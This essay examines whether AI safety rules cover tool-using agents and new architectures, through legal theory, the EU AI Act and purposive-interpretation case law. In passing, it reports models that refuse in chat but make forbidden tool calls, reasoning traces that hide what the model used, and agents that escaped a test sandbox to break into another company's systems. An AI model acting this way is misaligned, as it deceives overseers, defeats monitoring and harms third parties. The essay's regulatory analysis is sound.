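# When safety rules written for one kind of AI system should govern new architectures and tool-using systems

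## How a safety rule is tied to one kind of AI system

Legislatures set AI safety rules in statutes, regulators in guidance, and AI companies in policies on what they will test before a release. Some companies also write principles and train their models to follow them. Nearly all of these rules name a kind of system and set requirements for it or for the people who build it. Developers change what they build faster than rule-makers revise their texts, so somebody regularly has to decide whether a rule covers a system it wasn't written for.

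Suppose a rule requires the developer of a chatbot to test it for dangerous advice before release. The developer sends it several thousand requests for help with poisons, fraud and break-ins, and the chatbot declines nearly all of them. Six months later, the company gives the same model a web browser and a tool for running code, without retraining it. It is unclear whether the old test still satisfies the rule.

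There is a decent case that the developer has met the rule's wording, because the rule requires a test, the developer ran one, and the model is the same. But the test recorded only what the chatbot wrote, and the product now also takes actions.

Two preprints from 2026 measured how far a refusal in chat carries over to the use of tools. For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts on finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets that presented the same request as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus a more insistent framing. Twenty fixed checks flagged forbidden tool calls, such as a request for protected patient data. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent, depending on the model, led to an unsafe call once ordinary tools were available. The five models tested are open-weight, meaning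 anyone can download them, and are much less capable than the strongest systems. The 10 percent figure is less reassuring than it seems, because it belongs to Command R 7B, which called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models then near the frontier, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes wrote a refusal and made the forbidden call in the same exchange. This happened 219 times even when the model had been instructed to check that each call was authorised. That count is small in a data set of 17,420 runs, and the scoring was strict: in most of the test domains, any call to a tool that opened sensitive data counted as forbidden. Still, both studies suggest that passing the chat test is weak evidence of how the same model behaves with tools. Whether the rule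 requires another test is a separate question that depends on how the rule is structured.

### The parts of a rule

A safety rule has four parts. The scope term is the word or number that determines which systems the rule covers, here "chatbot". The requirement is what those systems must do, here undergo a test for dangerous advice before release. The purpose is the harm the rule is meant to prevent or the good it is meant to secure. In this example, the purpose is presumably to keep people from getting hurt with the chatbot's help, though a rule's text may not state its purpose. The issuing authority is whoever made the rule and can change it, such as a company that wrote its own testing policy, but not a court interpreting a statute.

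AI rules rely on the terms "model", "system" and "agent" to define their scope, but people use these terms loosely. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic papers. They found that the line between model and system was often blurred. For current neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (how the computer combines them), and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

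An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or using websites, as well as producing text. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this ability to act directly on its surroundings as the one important difference between an agent and earlier generative models. People disagree about which components an agent needs. Gupta and colleagues counted a model with a list of tools as an agent, even without memory or a planning component.

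The outcome in the opening example can depend on whether the rule says "model" or "system". If it applies to a "model", nothing relevant has changed, because the parameters and architecture are the same. If it applies to a "system", the browser and the code runner are new components, and the company is arguably releasing something new.

Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the boundary between a model and the system built on it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the system rather than the underlying model, because components around the model had drawn the material out. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service came back after OpenAI added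 disclosures. These changed the service but may well have left in the model whatever it had absorbed from the data.

### Why rules use proxies

The rule in the example could have applied to anything that might help someone do serious harm. It names chatbots because officials can check whether a product is a chatbot much more easily than they can predict, before its release, what harm it might help someone do. An easily checked feature that stands in for the danger is called a proxy. The training compute thresholds in some AI laws are also proxies.

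The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer set out the standard account of the drawbacks of proxies in his book *Playing by the Rules* (1991). He summarises it in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), where he describes a rule as a generalisation with a justification behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, rests on the idea that only responsible people should drive. The rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it catches cases outside its purpose, because it stops some fifteen-year-olds who would drive carefully. It is also under-inclusive, meaning that it misses cases within its purpose, because it does nothing about the many adults who drive recklessly. DeCew points out in a review of the book that Schauer does not regard such rules as defective. A bad fit in some cases raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

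On Schauer's account, a rule exists only to the extent that people follow it even in cases where it fits badly. Someone who goes back to the rule's justification every time, and departs from the rule whenever the two conflict, is using it as a rule of thumb. The usual argument for firm rules is that they make decisions predictable. Schauer thinks people often overstate this argument, and he puts more weight on who gets the power to decide. A police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles an hour has to measure speed, while an officer with orders to "ensure safe driving" has to decide what safe driving is. Similarly, a duty to run a named test on every chatbot leaves an AI developer little discretion, whereas a duty to make its products reasonably safe leaves the developer, at least at first, to judge its own work.

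Proxies also go out of date. Schauer borrows the term "open texture" for the possibility that even a rule with a perfect fit will give the wrong result in circumstances "neither imagined nor imaginable" when it was written. "Chatbot" was a reasonable proxy for a certain danger as long as such products only produced text. Once they can also send money or run programs, the unchanged rule covers a different range of dangers.

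Broadening a rule to repair a bad fit seems to take more authority than narrowing it. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. An official who lets in a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, while one who uses the sign to keep out bears and pigs broadens it, even though whoever wrote "dogs" may have meant to cover only dogs. Schauer cautions that this ranking assumes wrongly using official power is worse than wrongly failing to use it. Someone who worries more about a dangerous AI system that no rule covers could reasonably reverse the ranking.

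### Vehicles in the park

The best-known argument about words and purposes comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), which imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. H.L.A. Hart, who taught legal philosophy at Oxford, concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases around it. Human invention keeps producing new debatable cases, and the facts alone don't settle whether the word covers them, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding. With AI rules, that someone may now be a model working from written principles.

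Hart also criticized judges who list the features of a standard vehicle, such as running on land, carrying a person and propelling itself, and then require all of them in every case. That test counts an electric toy car as a vehicle but not a bicycle, regardless of why the park bans vehicles. A regulator could make the same mistake by counting a system as a "chatbot" only if it has a chat window, because the first chatbots had one.

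Hart allowed purpose a role in the penumbra, but his American opponent Lon Fuller thought that readers need it in every case, even easy ones. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked what happens if local patriots want to mount a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The word "vehicle" seems to cover the truck. Yet if the rule exists to keep the park quiet and safe for people strolling in it, a truck on a pedestal threatens neither. On Fuller's view, the car was an easy case only because it conflicts with any purpose such a rule might plausibly have.

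The truck is a slightly awkward example because, as Schauer (2008) notes in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, one could deny that a truck fixed to a pedestal is still a vehicle, and then the rule's words and purpose no longer conflict. He thinks Fuller undercut his own case by attacking the idea that words carry meaning from one context to another. The truck is a problem for the rule only because people already agree that trucks are vehicles. If the patriots had proposed a bed of poppies, nobody would have had anything to argue about. This seems right, and it matters for AI rules because a reader who lets a rule's purpose settle what its words mean can no longer see when the two diverge.

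Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger was asleep, but the law was aimed at people like the man with the blanket rather than at waiting passengers.

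### Four changes that strain AI rules

Tool use is the most familiar of the inventions now testing AI rules. A program around the model runs some of the model's outputs as commands and returns the results for the next step. A requirement to check what the model writes can miss what those commands do.

A second change concerns when the computing happens. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers inference-time scaling, which lets a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. The same model, with its trained parameters unchanged, can be much more capable at a high setting than at a low one. Neither a count of the operations used in training nor a safety test that the developer ran at the low setting reflects this difference.

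Developers can also train a small model to imitate many answers produced by a large one, a technique known as distillation. The small model may gain much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation, and so fall below a compute threshold that the large model exceeded.

The last change affects what an overseer can read. Many reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, and some safety checks rely on reading them. This record is already imperfect. Cartagena and Teixeira cite work by Chen and colleagues in which models that used a hint mentioned it in fewer than 20 percent of cases. Researchers have also tried designs in which the model carries its intermediate results forward as lists of numbers and writes no words until the answer. A rule requiring developers to monitor written reasoning could apply in full to such a model and leave them with no reasoning to read.

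### Words, purposes and four possible answers

Fuller's two men in the station show that a rule's words can apply to a case when its purpose does not, and vice versa. The table adds the two combinations in which words and purpose agree, and applies all four combinations to the rule about testing chatbots for dangerous advice.

| | The purpose reaches the system | The purpose does not reach the system |
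|---|---|---|
| **The words cover the system** | A new general-purpose chatbot, built on a larger model | A museum's chatbot that can only pick from forty fixed answers about tickets and opening hours |
| **The words do not cover the system** | An agent with no chat window, which takes tasks from another program and runs code | A spam filter |

The chatbot with the browser belongs in the top left cell on most readings, because it is still a chatbot and can still help someone do harm. But the required test misses much of what it can now do. The table sorts systems by the rule's scope term and purpose, not its requirement, so the rule can work badly even for a system in the easiest cell.

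Whoever has to decide has four options. The first is to apply the rule as written, which is clearly right for the new general-purpose chatbot. It may be right even for the museum, if the test costs little and exemptions would lead every company to ask for one. The second is to extend the rule by interpretation, such as by reading "chatbot" to include the agent without a chat window. How broadly the word can be read is open to argument, and Schauer thought this kind of broadening needed more authority.

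Another option is to adapt the rule by keeping its purpose but changing its requirements. For the chatbot with the browser, that would mean testing its tool calls as well as its answers. The last option is to leave the new system outside the rule and write a separate rule for it.

A company can adapt its own testing policy at once and has little excuse not to. But if the rule is a statute backed by fines and requires only a test of "dangerous advice", a developer who ran that test can fairly claim to have complied. The legislature would then have to add a duty to test tool calls.

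## When a rule's own definitions already cover the new system

Deciding whether a rule covers a new system starts with the rule's own wording. If the definitions already cover the system, nobody has to stretch a word's meaning or appeal to the rule's purpose, and Schauer's worry about who has the authority to broaden a rule doesn't arise. The check is fairly mechanical. Someone splits the definition of the term that sets the rule's scope into its elements and asks whether the new system meets each one. Working out which duties apply is harder, because a statute often attaches them to narrower terms, and a system that falls under the broad term may be subject to very few.

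AI agents under the European Union's AI Act are a good example. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the legal publisher Conventus Law points out that its text does not use the word "agent".

### An agent that runs a shop

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how, in 2025, the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small vending machine in its office. Claude was supposed to stock what employees wanted, set prices and make a profit. It lost money, partly because it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Suppose a company now sells a similar shop agent to offices in the EU.

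Article 3(1) of the Act defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as content or decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The shop agent meets this definition because it runs on computers, sets prices without asking anyone, works out what to order from sales and requests, and changes what is in the machine through its orders. The definition adds that a system "may" adapt after deployment, so an agent that never learns still qualifies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise finds that agents in general qualify, stating that an agent "satisfies every element of this definition".

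Article 3(63) defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. The shop agent as a whole is a system rather than a model, a distinction much like the one Sun and colleagues proposed. But the model inside it probably qualifies, since it could also write essays or summarise contracts.

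The two definitions therefore apply to different parts of the product, and often to different companies. The firm that sells the shop agent is the provider of an AI system, while the firm that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, describes agents in the same way in a talk, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*. He concludes that the Act's chapters on models and on high-risk systems can both apply to agents.

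### The Commission's answer and an objection

The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, takes this view too. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its public help desk, says that agents are not a separate category and that the two definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". But it says an agent will only "typically" contain a general-purpose model, because people use the word "agent" for quite different things. It also describes the Commission's regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary", and says the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, is still watching how the technology develops.

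The Commission reached this answer under some pressure from the European Parliament. In September 2025, the Green lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky asked how the Act would regulate agents and whether the Commission planned a dedicated strategy for them, citing the risks of autonomous operation, interaction between systems and misuse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied with "preliminary observations". Lagodinsky was not satisfied and warned that the Act's definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*).

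This objection looks weak as a reading of Article 3(1), though it has some basis in the text. The definition covers systems that generate outputs, and an agent that deletes a file or pays an invoice seems to do more than that. But the commands through which an agent acts are themselves outputs, and the Commission, in its answer, treats such commands as typical of agents. The Act also lists "decisions" among outputs, and outputs that can influence a virtual environment would seem to include one that deletes a file in it. The distinction between outputs and actions matters more for what the Act requires than for which systems it covers.

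In April 2026, Virkkunen gave a slightly different answer, saying that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, with the transparency rules for generative AI also applying (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). A general-purpose AI *system* is a third category, distinct from a general-purpose model, and can serve many purposes because it has such a model inside it. The shop agent might qualify, depending on how tightly the seller has restricted it to running shops. Agents sold as all-round office assistants fit the description well, though the label may not bring many duties with it.

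### What coverage brings

"AI system" is the widest scope term in the Act, but most of the substantive duties depend on narrower terms. The table shows how those terms apply to the shop agent.

| Scope term | Does it apply to the shop agent? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Yes | A ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities; supervision by national authorities |
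| AI system intended to interact directly with people | Yes, because it chats with customers | The provider must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI |
| High-risk AI system | Almost certainly not | None of the safety requirements for high-risk systems |
| General-purpose AI model | The model inside it probably qualifies | The model's provider must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
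| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Depends on the model | The model's provider must also evaluate it, attack it in tests, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and intrusion |

The row on high-risk systems matters most. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU product laws, or if its provider intends it for a use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Running a shop is not among them, so the losses on metal cubes would not breach any high-risk requirement. Neither would a similar failure in an agent that managed a company's much larger purchasing budget. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones. Staes-Polet calls their high-risk status an open question, though he expects many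 high-risk uses.

How the Act treats an agent can also change after the agent is sold. Suppose the office manager asks the shop agent to screen applicants for a part-time job restocking the machine. Recruitment is one of the listed areas, and under the Act, a customer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. The office manager's employer may now have obligations it doesn't know about. That may be harsh, but the manager did choose the new use. If the manager had only told the agent to keep the machine stocked, and the agent had advertised for help and ranked the replies by itself, it would be hard to say who intended that use.

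The Act also places duties on the model's provider, and these take some account of what agents do. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive when officials designate it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission also points to the Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow to demonstrate compliance. Under its safety chapter, providers of the most capable models should consider autonomous capabilities and use in agents when they manage risk. These provisions are useful, but they apply to the company that trained the model, and a company that connects the model to a bank account may have much lighter duties.

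### How the Act came to have two regimes

The split between systems and models dates from the Act's drafting. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about uses, with strict duties for software that screened job applicants and almost none for spam filters. The definition of "AI system" came from talks at the OECD, where governments wanted a shared definition. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) explain in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the proposal assumed a provider would build a system for a particular setting, such as running machinery or helping a judge, so the drafters could sort systems by intended purpose in advance.

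ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, did not fit this assumption. People used it for many purposes its developer hadn't chosen, and it showed that one company's model could be built into many other companies' products. Meyers and colleagues think that lawmakers could have kept the original structure and held the provider of each finished system responsible, whoever had trained the model. But system providers were already arguing that they could not take responsibility for flaws in another company's model, and model providers were replying that risks appeared only once someone built a product. Many people also thought that some risks came from the models themselves, regardless of how they were used. The lawmakers added separate rules for models and put the Commission in charge of those rules, leaving most supervision of systems to national authorities.

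In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), Risto Uuk disputes the idea that ChatGPT took the AI Act's drafters by surprise. Uuk works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. In his account, the institute and others warned about general-purpose AI in a consultation in August 2021. That November, Slovenia, then chairing the negotiations among member states, suggested that such AI might need its own treatment, and France took up the idea in 2022. The member states agreed on some obligations for general-purpose systems at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Parliament proposed a tiered regime for the underlying models in June 2023, and the negotiators settled the final version that December.

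Uuk concludes that the law adapted. He helped shape the provisions he defends, but the dates support his narrower claim that people had identified the gap well before ChatGPT drew wide attention to it. He also stresses that the Act created institutions that can keep adapting it, including the AI Office, a panel of 60 independent experts, and the Code of Practice, which its drafters can update without amending the law.

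Meyers and colleagues are less optimistic in their paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. They find that agents do not fit easily into either regime. An agent is a finished system, so the rules for models are not designed for it. Yet many agents are so general in purpose that the rules for systems, which depend on intended uses, don't suit them either. One agent might move in and out of the high-risk categories as its tasks change. A provider could design the agent to meet the high-risk requirements all the time, but that would in effect extend those requirements to uses that lawmakers had chosen to leave out. Much of the risk also depends on the customer who sets the agent's goals and permissions, whereas the Act puts most of the burden on the provider.

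The paper calls the category that Virkkunen would later choose, the general-purpose AI system, "underdeveloped". The Act requires providers of these systems to cooperate with companies that build high-risk systems on them, and it requires authorities to evaluate those that customers can use for high-risk purposes, but it says little else about them. If agents belong "mainly" in this category, they fall under the part of the Act with the fewest rules written for it.

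Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI services that the Act regulates, were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input. The authors say the views are their own. The claim that agents fit the Act badly does not depend on sympathy for the industry, since Gardhouse and colleagues, who want stronger oversight of agents, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that people can tell the provider from the customer. These assumptions might hold for conventional AI, they say, but fail for agents.

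Uuk's history is also less reassuring about agents than about models. Negotiators could add a chapter on models because the Act was still a draft. Lawmakers would now have to amend a law in force to add one on agents. The EU's 2026 revision of the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not add a chapter on agents. A lawmaker central to the negotiations wanted the revision to cover agents explicitly, according to MLex's *EU AI law changes should cover AI agents, ban sexual deepfakes*. Conventus Law reports that the Commission considered adding agents through the Omnibus and decided against it.

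### Technology neutrality and its price

The definition of "AI system" covers agents easily because its drafters followed technology neutrality, the principle that a rule should name functions or effects rather than particular techniques. Meyers and colleagues distinguish three ideas behind the phrase. One is fairness, meaning that products that do the same job should face the same rules whatever technology they use. Another is durability, since legislatures can't rewrite a statute every six months. The last is restraint, meaning that the law should not steer innovation towards one technical path.

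All three favour definitions based on what a thing does. Meyers and colleagues give the example of a 2002 EU law that defined electronic communications networks, roughly, as systems that carry signals by electromagnetic means, whatever information the signals convey. That definition has since covered many new technologies. Article 3(1) works similarly, since a system can "infer" how to produce its outputs through logical rules, training on labelled examples, or trial and error. A model that reasons without writing anything down would meet the definition as well as today's models do. On scope, the neutral wording has worked as its drafters wanted, because officials did not have to debate whether each new architecture counts as AI.

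A definition broad enough to cover nearly everything gives the provider of any particular system little guidance on what to do. The Act defines the vending machine agent, a medical scanner and a spam filter that learns from examples all as "AI systems", then sorts them by intended purpose. That works for the scanner and the filter, but it is harder to apply to an agent that will do whatever its owner asks. For such an agent, a neutral definition settles the easier question of whether the Act applies, but not what the provider must do.

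Neutral drafting also makes more work for companies and regulators. Companies have to discuss in good faith with regulators how a general rule applies, and regulators have to keep their guidance up to date. Meyers and colleagues concede that companies may find a general rule easier to game than a specific one, and that small firms may struggle to apply it. Many companies wanted specific, measurable criteria for general-purpose models instead, and officials settled on thresholds of training compute, which are tied to one way of building models. The Commission's guidelines on the meaning of "AI system" are also less neutral than the definition they explain. Meyers and colleagues seem largely untroubled by this, because the Commission can revise guidelines far more easily than Parliament and the member states can revise a statute.

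This division of labour seems sensible, provided that the guidance is issued and stays within the law it interprets. The Commission's transparency guidelines are a test of both conditions.

### Agents that meet strangers

Article 50(1) of the Act requires providers to design certain AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS sets out four conditions for a system to be covered. It must be an AI system under Article 3(1), its provider must intend it to interact with a natural person, the communication must be direct, and the system must actually be interacting with that person.

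A customer-service chatbot clearly meets all four. With an agent, the provider's intention is harder to establish. The seller of the shop agent expects it to chat with office workers, but may not have considered the wholesaler's clerk who opens its emails. The clerk never chose to deal with an AI and has less reason than the office workers to suspect that one is involved.

The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 in July 2026. The law firms Mishcon de Reya, in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), and William Fry, in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), describe how these guidelines treat agents. An agent that can interact with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. This applies whether the person instructed the agent or merely came across it, and also to products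 in which several agents work together. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, it must build disclosure into the agent's architecture, so that the agent identifies itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

Under this reading, the shop agent would have to tell the wholesaler's clerk that it is an AI and is ordering for a particular office. One prominent notice before the first contact is usually enough, although riskier situations, such as those involving vulnerable people, may call for reminders. An agent could therefore comply fully one day and imply the next that it is human by offering to deliver the drinks in person, wearing a blazer.

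Providers may skip the notice if it is obvious that the other party is an AI, but the Commission reads this exception strictly. According to Mishcon de Reya, it applies only when there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the expected audience. William Fry notes that people who know chatbots exist won't necessarily recognise one when they meet it.

A separate duty in Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. For agents, the Commission limits this to content that people will eventually perceive. If the shop agent makes a poster for a new drink, the provider must ensure the image is marked. Intermediate steps, source code, and messages that pass only between machines need no mark, so the duty doesn't cover most of what distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. That is reasonable for a duty meant to keep people from mistaking synthetic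 content for the real thing, but it doesn't help anyone trace what an agent did.

The guidelines are more useful to providers than the bare definition, but it is debatable whether they only explain the Act. Commenting on the draft of May 2026, Conventus Law argued that the Commission had gone further than the Act by requiring disclosure where interaction is plausible, not only where it is certain. The final test of what is "reasonably likely" sounds a little narrower than "plausible", but it is still noticeably broader than "intended". The Commission could fairly reply that a company selling an agent able to email anyone can hardly claim that it never intended the agent to interact with the people it emails.

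The duty to name the person behind the agent is harder to defend in this way. Article 50(1) requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but not whom the AI works for, and no definition of "AI system", however broad, would add that requirement. The duty is still sensible, because a clerk who knows only that an AI has placed an order doesn't know who will pay for it.

The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, states that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every language version, but the duties in Article 50 would apply from 2 August. Fines for breaching those duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.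 A company facing such a fine because its agent disclosed that it was an AI but did not name its owner could reasonably argue that the Act never required it to name the owner.

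## Reading a safety rule by its purpose

The term "AI system" in the EU's AI Act clearly covers agents, but other terms in the Act apply to them on one reading and not on another. When a rule's words allow more than one reading, courts and regulators often choose the one that best serves the rule's purpose. Lawyers call this purposive interpretation or, especially in EU law, teleological interpretation. Interpreters using this method choose only among the readings the existing rule allows, even if a different rule would be better for agents.

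The method has four steps:

1. State the harm that the rule answers.
2. List the readings that the rule's words allow.
3. Ask which of those readings deals with the harm.
4. Check the result against the rest of the law, starting with the neighbouring provisions.

The rule about testing chatbots for dangerous advice exists to prevent people from getting hurt with the product's help. "Chatbot" could mean a product with a chat window, or any product that responds to requests in ordinary language, whoever sends them. Only the wider reading covers the agent that has no chat window and gets its tasks from another program, and that agent can help someone do harm as easily as a chatbot can. But if the same policy has a separate chapter on automation tools, with its own tests, the wider reading would subject the agent to two sets of tests, and the narrower reading starts to look like the intended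 one. No reading of "chatbot" covers a spam filter, even if someone thinks spam filters are very dangerous.

### Where the method comes from

English judges set out the core of this method in *Heydon's Case* (1584). Shortly before Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, religious houses granted long leases of land that already had tenants, which would have left the Crown with much less. Parliament cancelled recent leases of any land in which somebody already had an "estate or interest" for life. Heydon held such a lease, but the existing tenants were copyholders, meaning they held the land only by the custom of the manor. It was debatable whether copyhold counted as an estate or interest. The court decided that it did, so Heydon lost his lease.

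The judges said that a reader should ask what the law was before the statute, what "mischief" that law had failed to deal with, what remedy Parliament chose, and why. The reader should then prefer the interpretation that would "suppress the mischief, and advance the remedy".

Parliament had leases like Heydon's in mind when it legislated, but Lord Wilberforce faced a harder problem in *Royal College of Nursing v DHSS* (1981), which concerned a medical procedure that doctors did not use when Parliament passed the Abortion Act 1967. The Act protected people from prosecution when a registered medical practitioner terminated a pregnancy, which in 1967 normally meant surgery by a doctor. A few years later, hospitals began to induce abortions with drugs, and nurses carried out much of the procedure, over many hours, on a doctor's instructions. The Royal College wanted to know whether its members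 were breaking the law.

Lord Wilberforce said that courts should presume that Parliament legislated for the world it knew. A new state of affairs can fall under an Act if it belongs to the "same genus of facts" as those its policy was meant for, or if the Act has a clear purpose that only the wider reading can fulfil. Courts should be less willing to extend an Act that Parliament designed to be restrictive, and much less willing if the new subject is "different in kind or dimension". Courts may not fill a gap by guessing what Parliament would have done if it had known of the new facts.

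Lord Wilberforce then applied this test and concluded that the Act did not protect the nurses. Three of the five judges disagreed, because they thought a doctor who prescribes the treatment and stays responsible for it throughout is the person who terminates the pregnancy. Later courts treated Lord Wilberforce's test as authoritative even though he was in the minority. The case suggests that careful readers can agree on how to read a statute and still disagree about what it covers.

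The EU's Court of Justice interprets a provision by considering its wording, its objectives, its context and EU law as a whole. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) call this approach settled. The Court therefore considers purpose in every case, much as Fuller recommended, not only when the wording is unclear. But it said in *European Central Bank v Germany* (2005) that interpretation cannot deprive clear and precise wording of all effect.

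### Cloned embryos

In the British case *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), the judges considered whether to extend two provisions of the same Act to a new technology, and extended only one.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 banned creating or using a human embryo outside the body without a licence from a public authority. It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". *Quintavalle, cloning and the Purposive Approach* (Howells, 2010) explains that about a decade later, scientists wanted to create human embryos by cell nuclear replacement, the cloning method that produced Dolly the sheep. They would replace the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with one from an ordinary body cell, then prompt the egg to develop without fertilisation.

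The government assumed that the authority could license such research. The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, went to court to argue that it couldn't, because a cloned embryo was not an "embryo" under the Act. In November 2001, Mr Justice Crane agreed in the High Court. He held that the Act covered only embryos created by fertilisation, which cloned embryos are not. The Alliance had won, but the Act now seemed not to regulate human cloning at all. Within weeks, Parliament passed a short statute that banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman. Laboratory research on cloned embryos remained outside any licensing scheme until the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in January 2002.

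The House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed with the Court of Appeal. Lord Bingham said the court's task was to give effect to Parliament's purpose "within the permissible bounds of interpretation". Parliament had wanted to control the creation and use of live human embryos outside the body, and he saw no reason why it would have wanted to leave some of them uncontrolled. He thought it had mentioned fertilisation because it knew of no other way to make an embryo. The Lords read "where fertilisation is complete" as specifying when the Act begins to protect an embryo, not which embryos it protects.

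Using Lord Wilberforce's test, Lord Bingham found that cloned embryos belonged to the same genus as fertilised ones because the two are very similar organisms. Lord Steyn added that courts should generally read a statute as "always speaking", applying its words to present conditions, unless Parliament passed it to deal with one particular problem. Lord Bingham illustrated the limits of this approach with an old Act about dogs, which could cover an animal that people only later came to regard as a dog but could not cover cats.

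The Lords also rejected the Alliance's second argument, which concerned another section of the Act. That section prohibited the authority from licensing one specific procedure, replacing the nucleus "of a cell of an embryo". The Alliance said that if the judges were going to read the definition by its purpose, they should read this ban the same way, because Parliament had plainly meant to stop cloning.

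The two provisions differ most clearly in their wording. "Where fertilisation is complete" can describe a stage of development, even if that is not the first reading to come to mind. The ban refers to a cell of an embryo, which cannot be an unfertilised egg. In cell nuclear replacement there is no embryo until the procedure is over, so applying the ban would have meant replacing the word "embryo" with "egg".

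Reading the definition narrowly would also have had different consequences from reading the ban narrowly. Under a narrow definition, anyone could have made cloned embryos in a laboratory without a licence. A commentary published by the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity concerned with fertility and genetics, pointed out that cloning other than for reproduction would have been effectively unregulated. A narrow reading of the ban left no such gap, because researchers would still need a licence and the authority could refuse one. In Lord Wilberforce's terms, only the definition had a clear purpose that a narrow reading would leave unfulfilled.

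Another commentary from the same charity, *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, disputes Lord Bingham's claim that Parliament did not know an embryo could exist without fertilisation. According to the commentary, the Warnock Report, the 1984 inquiry that led to the Act, had described cell nuclear replacement. If so, Parliament may have chosen the word "fertilisation" deliberately. This is a serious objection to Lord Bingham's history, but it gives the Alliance's first argument only limited help, because a Parliament that knew about cloning and worried about it would have had even less reason to leave cloned embryos uncontrolled. It helps the Alliance's argument about the ban more, although the wording of the ban would still count against that argument.

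Parliament amended the Act in 2008 and removed the reference to completed fertilisation from the definition. That suggests legislators were content with the result of the Lords' ruling, though it doesn't prove the Lords were right about what Parliament meant in 1990.

### Is a break-in a "serious incident"?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. Whether this incident counts as "serious" depends on a definition in another part of the Act.

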